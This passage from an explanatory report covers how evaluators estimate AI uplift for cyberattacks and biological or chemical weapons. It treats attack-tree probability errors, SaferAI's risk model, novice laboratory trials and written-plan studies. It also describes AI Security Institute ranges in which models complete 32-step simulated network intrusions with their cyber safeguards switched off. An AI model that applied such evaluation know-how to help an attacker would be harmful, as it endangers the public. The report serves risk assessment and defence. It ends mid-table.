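The chance that at least one of several independent routes works does not meet Mauw and Oostdijk's conditions, although they thought that all reasonable measures used in practice would. For example, a thief might have a 50% chance of getting past an alarm, and then be able to pick the lock (20%) or cut the safe open (30%). The chance that at least one of these two methods works is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%, so the thief's overall chance is 0.5 × 0.44 = 22%. If the tree is redrawn as two complete routes, "alarm and picking" (10%) and "alarm and cutting" (15%), the same calculation gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.85 = 23.5%, because it treats the thief as having two independent chances to beat the alarm.

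This error can be very large. Suppose the thief has only a 10% chance of getting past the alarm, but then has ten ways to open the safe, each with a 50% chance of working. The correct answer is just under 10%, but combining ten complete routes of 5% each as if they were independent gives 40%. Combining the totals for attack scenarios that all depend on one difficult step can therefore greatly exaggerate the danger. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues avoid this by calculating the chance of a shared step directly.

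Shared steps can distort cost estimates too, as Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) show in *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*. In their example, an intruder has to get through an office turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, following an employee through the door costs $80, and a forged badge, which works at either, costs $100. The bottom-up calculation takes the cheapest option at each barrier and gives $30 + $80 = $110. But if one badge opens both, the intruder can get in for $100.

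The distinction also affects uplift. Suppose a tool cut the price of a forged badge to $40. If the intruder needed a separate badge for each barrier, the cost of the cheapest attack would fall by $40, from $110 to $70. If one badge opened both barriers, the cost would fall by $60, from $100 to $40. An AI model that teaches a skill an attacker needs at several stages is like the shared badge, and a tree that lists the skill separately under each stage can understate the uplift.

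In *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) proved that finding the best attack in a tree with shared steps is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large tree. Analysts can often split the tree into parts that share no steps and solve each part separately. The simple calculation still works for some measures, such as the skill an attack requires, which depends only on the hardest step and so doesn't change if a step is counted twice.

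### Attackers who are good at everything

Steps can also be linked by a common cause, such as the attacker's skill. If half of all thieves are skilled and succeed at any step 90% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and succeed 10% of the time, tests on randomly chosen thieves would give 50% for every step. For a chain of five steps, multiplying gives 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, but the true figure is about 30%, because the skilled thieves usually get through all five.

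Ignoring differences in skill makes chains of steps look too hard, but it makes sets of alternatives look too easy. If thieves can try two routes, the OR rule gives a 75% chance of success, but the true figure is 59%, because a clumsy thief who fails at one route will probably fail at the other.

Multiplying averages can also distort estimates of uplift. Suppose an AI model turned half of the clumsy thieves into skilled ones. The average for each step would rise from 50% to 70%, and multiplying these averages would make the five-step attack seem 5.4 times as likely to succeed. Its actual chance of success would rise from about 30% to 44%, making it 1.5 times as likely. An evaluator who multiplied the averages would underestimate the original danger and greatly overestimate the model's effect.

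*A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions* (Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, 2014) calls the independence assumption "unrealistic for real-life situations". It adds a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one event to another means that the first affects the chance of the second. The tree still shows which combinations of steps achieve the goal, and the network gives the probability of each. The sum of these probabilities is the chance of reaching the goal.

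In their example, a computer user has a 60% chance of having installed antivirus software. The software has a 90% chance of running if it is installed and no chance otherwise, so the chance that it is both installed and running is 54%. Someone who knew only the overall chances of it being installed (60%) and running (54%), and assumed the two were independent, would multiply them and get 32%.

The drawback is that the network for this small example needs twelve probabilities, while six independent actions would need only six. This is because an action that depends on two others needs a probability for each of the four combinations of their outcomes. Kordy and colleagues made up their figures by intuition and left how to get better ones to other research.

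### Routes nobody drew

The OR rule also assumes that the tree contains every route. To allow for others, an analyst can add a "leak" term, *l*, for the chance that some unlisted route works:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − *l*)(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

This is the probability version of Schneier's leaf for an "unknown attack". If there is a 20% chance that something else would open the safe, a thief who can pick and cut succeeds 55% of the time instead of 44%. Doubling the chance of picking the lock then raises the total to 66%, which is 1.2 times as high, compared with 1.3 times without the leak. Leaving out the leak therefore makes help with the listed routes look more important than it is. If the new tool also helped with the unlisted routes, leaving out the leak could instead understate the tool's effect.

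### How SaferAI combines its estimates

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply SaferAI's method to nine types of cyberattack. For each one they calculate expected harm per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 thieves each try to open three safes a year, succeed 10% of the time and take $50,000 from each safe they open. The expected loss is 20 × 3 × 0.1 × $50,000 = $300,000 a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the loss would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07. A test that measured only success rates would show an increase of 20%.

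Only the chance of success needs anything like an attack tree. The team considered drawing a full tree for a typical computer network but decided against it because no single network could represent all the others, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. The team instead used the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, which are broad aims such as getting in, running malicious code and moving between machines. Each scenario includes only essential tactics, so the attacker must succeed at all of them. The team divides some tactics into specific techniques joined by AND, OR or CHOICE, so the model is a chain of tactics with small trees attached to some of them.

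The experts estimate the chance of each tactic given success at the one before it, whereas the chain rule uses the chance given success at all the earlier ones. This shortcut is exact if nobody can reach a step without completing every step before it. But the team says that the tactics needn't follow the order of the attack and that an attacker may use some of them several times. The shortcut is then only an approximation, and the experts have to combine several uses of a tactic into one number.

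The risk model represents the AI's ability using two sets of test tasks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). Experts answer questions of the form "if this is the hardest task the AI can do, how likely is the attacker to succeed at this step?" They estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage in the same way. In the Bayesian network, the AI's ability is a common cause of all these factors, so a more capable AI can raise several of them together. The network doesn't treat the attacker's skill as a common cause, but each scenario specifies one of the five levels of attacker, which removes much of the variation in skill.

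Each estimate is a range, not a single number, so the team combines them by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual harm. It repeats this many times. Using only one expert's ranges in each run preserves that person's general optimism or pessimism instead of letting another expert's offset it.

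The ranges matter because they are often lopsided. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If a burglary costs at least $10,000, most likely $20,000 and at most $210,000, the mean is $50,000, so multiplying only the most likely values would badly underestimate the expected harm.

### What the model leaves out

The method paper lists several simplifications besides setting the leak to zero. One is that the model doesn't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although Murray and colleagues expect easier attacks to attract more people. The model does include AI's average effect on the number of attackers, which experts estimate, but it doesn't raise that number in the simulated cases where attacks turn out to be easier.

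Suppose that a new safe is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, 10 thieves each try it once and 10% succeed. If it is weak, 30 thieves each try it once and 30% succeed. The expected number of burglaries is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5. Multiplying the average number of thieves by the average success rate gives 20 × 20% = 4, which is a fifth too low.

To save effort, the team didn't ask experts how AI would change any probability that was already 85% or higher. Raising one such probability to 100% would increase an attack's chance of success by at most 18%, but raising four of them from 85% to 100% would nearly double it.

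Steps that can't fail cause a different difficulty. In some scenarios the team gives research on the target a 100% chance of success, because the attack wouldn't begin without it. AI can still improve that research, so the estimates for later steps have to include the benefit. If a test found a model very helpful with research, it would then be unclear where to use that result in the calculation.

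The model also treats every tactic as either a success or a failure, and it leaves out improvements in defences. The team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, which may be true at first but becomes a less safe assumption the further ahead the model projects.

### Results for nine cyberattacks

The team compared a world without useful AI with one in which attackers had unrestricted access to the best models of late 2025. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. The table shows the direction of change. Attackers range from hobbyists (level 1) to highly capable states (level 5).

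| Scenario | Attacker level | Chance of success | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Higher | Higher |
| Data breach | 2 | No improvement | Higher |
| Stealing and selling login details | 2 | Higher | Higher |
| Overloading websites (denial of service) | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | 3 | Higher | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Higher | Lower |
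| Sabotage, small infrastructure site | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure site | 4 | Higher | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | No improvement | Lower |

AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. When the team modelled an AI able to do even the hardest test tasks, expected harm rose well above the 2025 level. That case may now be more relevant than the 2025 case for steps tied to Cybench, because *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives a best Cybench score of about 93% by July 2026, and the team's 2025 case used 55%. BountyBench remained much harder than Cybench.

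No single factor explained the increases, and success rates alone aren't enough to assess them. In the data breach scenario, AI didn't make a breach more likely to succeed, but it produced one of the two largest increases in the number of attacks. For ransomware against large companies, success became more likely but expected harm fell, partly because the simulated experts lowered their estimates of the ransom. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of change. The simulated experts thought the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure would limit it.

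To divide the credit between factors, the team compared the logarithms of their gains, which add up when the gains multiply. If AI doubled the number of attackers and made success 1.5 times as likely, the total would triple, and the increase in attackers would get 63% of the credit. According to the report's summary, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The detailed results also list moving between machines and gaining higher privileges. But the pattern was inconsistent, and in some scenarios the chance of getting in fell even though total harm rose.

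The team also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on bigger targets, but found no clear ones for ransomware. For sabotage, the number of attackers rose more for large sites than for small ones, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

The two decreases in harm are doubtful because they could partly come from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty. The experts reasoned that 2025 tools might mislead attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. In the burglary example, replacing the range of $10,000 to $210,000 with one of $15,000 to $31,000 would cut the mean loss from $50,000 to $21,000, although the most likely loss would still be $20,000.

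The largest increase, for phishing, is plausible, but it also warrants caution because the test scores provide little of the support for it. Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither set of test tasks measures, so the simulated experts had to infer from hacking puzzles how well an AI would write a convincing email.

### How far apart the estimates were

Estimates of total harm generally became more spread out as the assumed AI became more capable. In the only scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, where the simulated experts' figures were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying the factors magnified the disagreement, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm could be more than ten times as high as the simulated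 experts'.

The humans' distribution was also very lopsided, with more than three quarters of the simulated outcomes below the mean. A few extreme estimates therefore had a large influence on the headline figure. Holding any one factor constant wouldn't have removed most of the uncertainty, because all four contributed similar amounts.

Even these wide ranges may be too narrow. They describe uncertainty about the average harm in a year, and the team warns that experts find it hard to allow for rare disasters when they estimate an average. If most of the damage comes from a few exceptional attacks, the model probably underestimates the total.

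Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to prioritise. That is reasonable where a comparison doesn't depend on the shape of the ranges or on skills that the test tasks don't measure. The espionage result shows that even the direction of an effect can be unreliable, since taken at face value it implies that giving a state's hackers a better tool slightly reduces risk.

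## Do gains on single steps carry through to the whole task?

So far, help with single steps hasn't reliably led to success on a whole task. Only a few studies have measured both, and most of them had few participants, assessed written plans or used models that are now old. In a rough check against these studies, the multiplication rules predicted novices' success in a laboratory rather badly.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

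In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet plus the best models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

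Three of the tasks were "core" tasks, which together model the essential path to producing a virus. The trial used a low-risk virus.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
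| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the whole set. None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the AI group's lead on that task was significant, with success rates of 80% and 63%.

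If the gains on the core tasks multiplied, people with AI would have completed all three about 1.25 × 0.85 × 1.54 ≈ 1.6 times as often as people without it. They completed all three only 0.79 times as often. But only nine people did so, four with AI and five without. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, the ratio would have been almost 2. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also notes that one or two lucky participants could shift the result. The 95% confidence interval for the observed ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible both with the gains carrying through in full and with AI making things worse.

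The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they got, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To get more out of the data, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues describe this as probably a modest effect. Using the same model, they estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for the core sequence, compared with about 2.7 times if three gains of 1.4 had compounded.

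### Where multiplication went wrong

The success rates are a better test than the ratios of whether results on single steps multiply. Participants could attempt to produce the virus only after growing cells, so the success rate for virus production already includes that step. If success at assembling DNA were independent of success at the other two tasks, about 3% of the AI group (16% × 18%) and 2% of the internet group (18% × 12%) would have completed all three. In fact, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

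People who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another. In the internet group, five of the nine people who produced the virus also assembled the DNA, compared with 18% of the whole group. In the AI group, four of the 14 who produced the virus also assembled the DNA, compared with 16% of the whole group. Differences in skill would produce this pattern, but dropouts may also have contributed. The analysis counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as not completing the trial, and someone who leaves early is likely to fail several tasks at once. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who multiplied the separate success rates would have judged the whole set of tasks to be two or three times as hard as it was.

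The team also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The AI group was ahead on all of them except the final step of assembling DNA. In the statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96% for each task. The results for the steps aren't independent, because anyone who reached a late step was also counted as having passed the earlier ones. But they are consistent with AI helping people to get started, and they show that a test of early steps could have given a more alarming result than a test of the finished product.

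Even this trial's version of the whole task left out some of the work. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, and gave participants ready-made ingredients for producing the virus, so they didn't have to continue from the DNA they had assembled. Hong and colleagues warn that completing the tasks in this form doesn't necessarily mean someone could set up a laboratory or carry out a full project.

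A real attacker would have to do much more than laboratory work, so a gain there may also lead to a smaller increase in the risk of actual harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical finding of fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

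### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

In the DNA assembly task, people chose materials and a method on a computer, then did the lab work by hand. By the original count, 60 people in the AI group asked for materials, 56 of them asked for the right ones, and 12 succeeded. It looked as though AI had helped nearly everyone complete the computer part, but most had then failed at the lab work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) challenge that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, they reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people who asked for the right materials also asked for wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 people were using the wrong materials and another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 who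 could have succeeded. The table shows what each count implies.

| | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| People who asked for materials | 60 | 60 |
| People who made a workable choice | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success at choosing | 93% | 48% |
| Success at the hands-on work | 21% | 41% |
| Success at both | 20% | 20% |

Both counts give the same overall result, but they differ on which step limited success, and this changes the predicted effect of a better model. If all 60 people had chosen correctly, the original count implies that about 13 would have succeeded, hardly more than the actual 12, while the reanalysis implies about 25.

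The 41% is probably too high. As Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the people who chose wrongly would have failed at the lab work anyway, and the people who chose correctly may have been more capable overall. The counts also cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people with just the internet chose any better. But the transcripts show that the models often gave bad advice on a problem that needed no laboratory skill. Hong and colleagues had also reported that the models frequently suggested incorrect materials, and that people with AI submitted their first requests sooner but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as everyone else.

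According to the reanalysis, models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. It concludes that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for this step, where the newer models remove a known obstacle, but the result again covers only one step. Novices haven't repeated the trial with those models, and even if they succeeded twice as often at assembling DNA, they would still have to produce the virus, which 82% of the AI group failed to do.

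### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn only by practice, such as recognising by eye that cells are unhealthy. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and include muscle memory and sense memory, which reading can't provide. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) treats what people can do at the bench as more important than benchmark scores, but leaves open how far AI lowers the barrier. In an attack tree, the strong version of the argument puts hands-on skill under an AND node, as a required step that no chatbot can supply. Gains on all the other steps would then be of little use to a novice.

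Some of Active Site's findings support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a technique by watching it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Even by the generous count, most of the people who had chosen the right materials and method didn't assemble the DNA.

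The results for growing cells are hard for Olvera to explain. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be hard because researchers traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without one. It was also the task on which AI made the clearest difference, while the models failed to help with choosing materials, which requires only information. If tacit knowledge were the full explanation, AI should have helped more with choosing materials than with growing cells.

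The strong version therefore looks wrong for at least one laboratory skill. A weaker version, that more difficult procedures need more practice than a novice can get, could still be true. Participants had weeks in a well-equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts, so many of them presumably learned tacit knowledge through trial and error. Someone working in secret with scarce materials might not have that chance. Active Site also points out that the virus in its study is generally simpler to make than some others.

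The gap between computer and laboratory results also appears across studies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the trial with a 2026 study in which novices did eight sets of biology tasks entirely on a computer. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet. The two studies had different tasks and participants, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much uplift is lost in the laboratory. It is still a good reason not to assume that a large gain on a computer means a large gain in the laboratory.

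### Scoring each stage and the entire plan

Evaluators can use written plans to study a whole attack without anyone carrying it out. In the study published by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in July 2026, Gupta and colleagues collected plans from 527 people with a little relevant education. Each participant received a fictional attacker to imitate, a budget, a type of weapon and a target, and had to plan the remaining stages. Sixty-seven specialists, some technical and others expert in terrorism or organised crime, rated each stage on criteria such as accuracy, completeness and chance of success. They also estimated the chance that the entire plan would work.

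The study separates two kinds of help. "Generative uplift" is help with creating a plan from nothing, and "revisionist uplift" is help with improving a plan that already exists. To measure both, the team divided participants into three groups:

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plans without AI | Revises the plan with AI |
| Control | Plans without AI | Does not take part |
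| Treatment | Plans with AI | Does not take part |

The researchers measured help with creating a plan by comparing the treatment group's plans with all the plans from people who had only a search engine. They measured help with revising by comparing the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans.

The distinction is useful because attackers need different kinds of help. A thief who doesn't know how to open a safe might get a passable plan from a model, while a thief whose plan has one flaw needs help finding it. In at least one weapon domain, the two measures showed statistically significant changes in opposite directions, so an evaluator who tested only one kind of help would have missed the opposite result and might have been falsely reassured. One weakness of the revision test is that no group spent a second day revising without AI, so any improvement includes whatever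 people would have gained from the extra time alone.

Partly for this reason, it's sensible that the team required both kinds of evidence before calling uplift "material". The difference had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale on one or more measures, both for creating and for revising. But most of the measures applied to a single stage, so "material uplift" in this study can mean that a model helped substantially with one stage without necessarily making the whole attack more likely to succeed.

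Ratings of entire plans help fill that gap. The table shows the specialists' average estimates for plans made with AI. Where the averages differed between technical and operational specialists, or between the two kinds of plan, the table shows the lowest.

| Domain | Expert-level instruction from the model | Material uplift | Chance of delivering the weapon | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
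| Chemical | 69% | No | 11% | 11% (above benchmark) |
| Biological | 19% | No | 7% | 2.6% |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | 23% (above benchmark) | 21% (above benchmark) |
| Nuclear | 26% | No | 8% | Not rated |

The benchmarks reflect how often known attempts of each kind have succeeded. Only the radiological plans passed on every measure, so in that domain the evidence about single steps is consistent with the evidence about the whole task.

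In chemistry, the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level about as often as in the radiological domain (69% against 68%), yet they found no improvement in the science of the chemical plans. The closest thing to uplift was on the operational side of revised plans. Good teaching evidently didn't lead to better plans, perhaps because people could find the same information with a search engine or couldn't use the advice.

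The last two columns of the table don't show how much AI raised the chance of a successful attack, because they rate the plans made with AI without comparing them to plans made without it. The study also couldn't detect help with choosing the weapon or the target, which are early steps in its own threat chain, because the organisers had chosen both in advance. The ratings are also guesses about events that nobody can safely test, which Gupta and colleagues call an unavoidable property of such research. Even a workable plan can fail in practice. By the reanalysis of the Active Site trial, 29 people had a workable choice of materials and method for a fairly basic task, and 17 of them still failed. A specialist who rates a written plan has to guess at failures of that kind.

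### Small trials and old models

Reflection's trial of its Beam model, published in November 2026, also relied on written plans. It was too small for its finding of no material uplift to be strong evidence. A model that raised people's chance of success from 20% to 50% would have a serious effect, but about three in four trials with ten people in each group would show no statistically significant difference.

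The uncertainty matters more for Beam than for most models. *Beam Model Technical Report* introduces it as Reflection's first open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. If a larger trial later found uplift, Reflection could restrict its own service but couldn't retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

In an earlier planning study, published in 2024, RAND assigned 15 small teams to plan biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and an AI model. As Gupta and colleagues summarise it, the plans did not differ significantly in viability (*p* = 0.64). With only 15 teams, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and the models dated from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 100 participants, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also covers, found at most a mild and non-significant gain in accuracy. People still cite both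 studies as evidence that AI gives little uplift, but the models tested are now several generations old. RAND itself published a paper in 2025 titled *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

Better trials have this problem too. In a post for the evaluation group METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's authors writes that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but a developer typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The author suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. This would work only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, so it wouldn't help much with a model like Beam.

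A trial that finds no uplift is more likely to go out of date than one that finds some, because later models will probably help people at least as much as the model tested. The next model may change a null result, and so may the same model once people learn to use it. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although that might have helped them work out what was going wrong. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

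### Thirty-two steps without a person

Evaluators can rerun an end-to-end test far more cheaply when the model works alone. In cybersecurity, they use a range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) described The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a model's score is the share of steps it completes, and each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

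The UK's AI Security Institute runs the range and has since built harder ones. The table combines results from two of the institute's publications, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and from *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), Thesis9's news report on the newest test.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the end |
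|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The institute also tests models on separate hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved the six longest, each of which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same once the institute removed a limit on tokens. But Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 60% of attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 30%. This isn't a direct test of the multiplication rule, because the separate tasks aren't the 32 steps of the range, but near-perfect scores on long tasks didn't guarantee success on a longer one.

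If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step 90% of the time would finish the attack only 3% of the time. It would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% to finish 60% of the time. A test of single steps would barely detect the difference between 96% and 98%, even though it doubles the chance of a complete attack. Real models can go back and try again, so the true relationship is looser, but this calculation helps explain how end-to-end results can rise sharply while scores on separate tasks seem flat.

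In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. By December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models could reliably solve Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. An evaluator who took a failed run that spring as a sign of a lasting limit would have been wrong within months. Some failures also come from the test itself, such as its token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that larger token budgets substantially improved results on several benchmarks, including cybersecurity ones, and the institute thinks models would do better on The Last Ones with more than 100 million tokens.

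These samples are small too. With ten attempts each, two equally good models could get 6 and 3 successes by chance. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is more informative, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of doing that.

The ranges cover less of an attack than the phrase "end-to-end" suggests. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to a small, undefended network, so its score doesn't measure breaking in or avoiding defenders. In the Zero Energy test, no security team was watching, the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. There was also no comparison of people with and without the model, so the results show what a model can do by itself against a simulated network, but not how much it would add to what a skilled criminal can already do.

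## What happened when bioterrorism risk was put into an event tree?

In its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, finished in 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tried to calculate the risk of a biological attack from estimates for individual steps. The scientists whom the government asked to review the work advised against using the result. The assessment is classified, but much of the argument about it is public, so it is the best precedent for anyone who wants to put numbers on a tree for AI misuse.

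### Seventeen stages and 28 agents

In 2004, a presidential directive required regular assessments of biological threats, to help the government decide where to spend money on defence. DHS gave the work to the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor. Battelle adapted probabilistic risk assessment, a method engineers had used to study nuclear power plant accidents. In this method, analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, then estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

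The fullest public account of the tree is a chapter in the National Academies' review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. The tree's 17 stages covered selection, acquisition, production, transport, attack and response. At some stages the terrorists made a choice, and at others the authorities had a chance to detect or stop them. Experts estimated the probability of each outcome, often given what had happened at earlier stages. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gave the probability of a complete scenario.

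Separate models estimated how many people each scenario would kill. The analysts multiplied each scenario's deaths by its probability and added up the results for each of 28 biological agents. They ran a separate tree for each agent, as if the terrorists had already chosen it, then weighted the results by the estimated probability of that choice. A tree could have 350 million paths, but many ended early, for example with an arrest. One agent's tree had only 1,184 scenarios, and the largest had 192,928. A typical scenario might have a probability of about one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands or higher.

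The main product was a chart that ranked the agents by expected deaths and showed a range of uncertainty for each.

### Choices treated as chance

DHS asked the National Research Council to review the method. The council's final report, *A Call for Change* (2008), objected most strongly to how the tree handled terrorists' decisions. Experts had assigned fixed probabilities to those decisions, as they might to a valve failure in a reactor, even though terrorists look for the weakest point to attack.

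Suppose cutting a safe open works 60% of the time and picking the lock works 50% of the time. Experts believe thieves cut in 80% of burglaries and pick in the other 20%, so the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. The owner then adds a steel plate, which reduces the chance of cutting through to 10%. If the event tree keeps the 80/20 split, it gives 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, a drop of 40 percentage points. But thieves who know about the plate will all pick the lock and succeed 50% of the time, so the actual drop is 8 points.

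The committee concluded that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the 2006 model, the probability of terrorists choosing an agent would have stayed the same even if a discovery had completely changed the estimate of the harm it would cause.

Five committee members make the case in plainer terms in a commentary, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They imagine applying the same method to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Experts would have given small probabilities to that target and that weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This analogy is weaker than the committee's main argument, because a tree adds up thousands of exact scenarios and is supposed to give each one a tiny probability. The main argument is about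 the fixed choices, which are a problem even if every probability was right when the experts gave it.

In a technical review of a draft of the report, DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had considered terrorists' aims and abilities when they gave their estimates. A committee member had accepted at a meeting that this was possible. The reply answers the charge that DHS forgot terrorists can think, but it doesn't show that the estimates would still be right if defences changed. DHS was using the tree to study such changes, including better medical treatment.

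### Ranges, formulas and detail

The experts had given a range for each probability instead of a single number. The committee showed that using the average of each range would have produced the same calculated distribution of deaths. For example, if an expert thinks a bribe is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of working, the chance that it works is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%, the same as if the expert had simply said 30%.

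This shortcut works only if the uncertainty about each step is unrelated to the uncertainty about the others, as Washburn (2008) explains in *Review of BTRA Modeling*, an independent review printed with the committee's report. Otherwise, multiplying the averages gives the wrong answer, as it does when some thieves are better than others at every step. The 2006 tree had no such links, so the committee was right about it. The shortcut doesn't work for an AI risk model that carries one expert's optimism through several steps, as SaferAI's does.

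DHS defended the ranges on other grounds, saying that without them officials would have accepted a simple ranking from 1 to 28 as sound. That is a good reason to show uncertainty, but the chart showed only part of it. Washburn points out that the ranges reflected the experts' uncertainty about the probabilities but not how much the outcome of an attack could vary. If the experts had been certain of every probability, each range would have shrunk to a point, even for an agent that might kill very few people or very many.

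The clearest mathematical error concerned repeat attacks. Suppose a burglar who has opened one safe continues until an attempt fails, and each further attempt succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of successful burglaries is 1 / (1 − *p*). The table compares this with the assessment's formula and Battelle's proposed correction.

| Version | Formula | Result if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
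| 2006 assessment | 1 + *p* / (1 + *p*)² | 1.25 |
| Battelle's correction | 1 + *p* / (1 − *p*)² | 91 |
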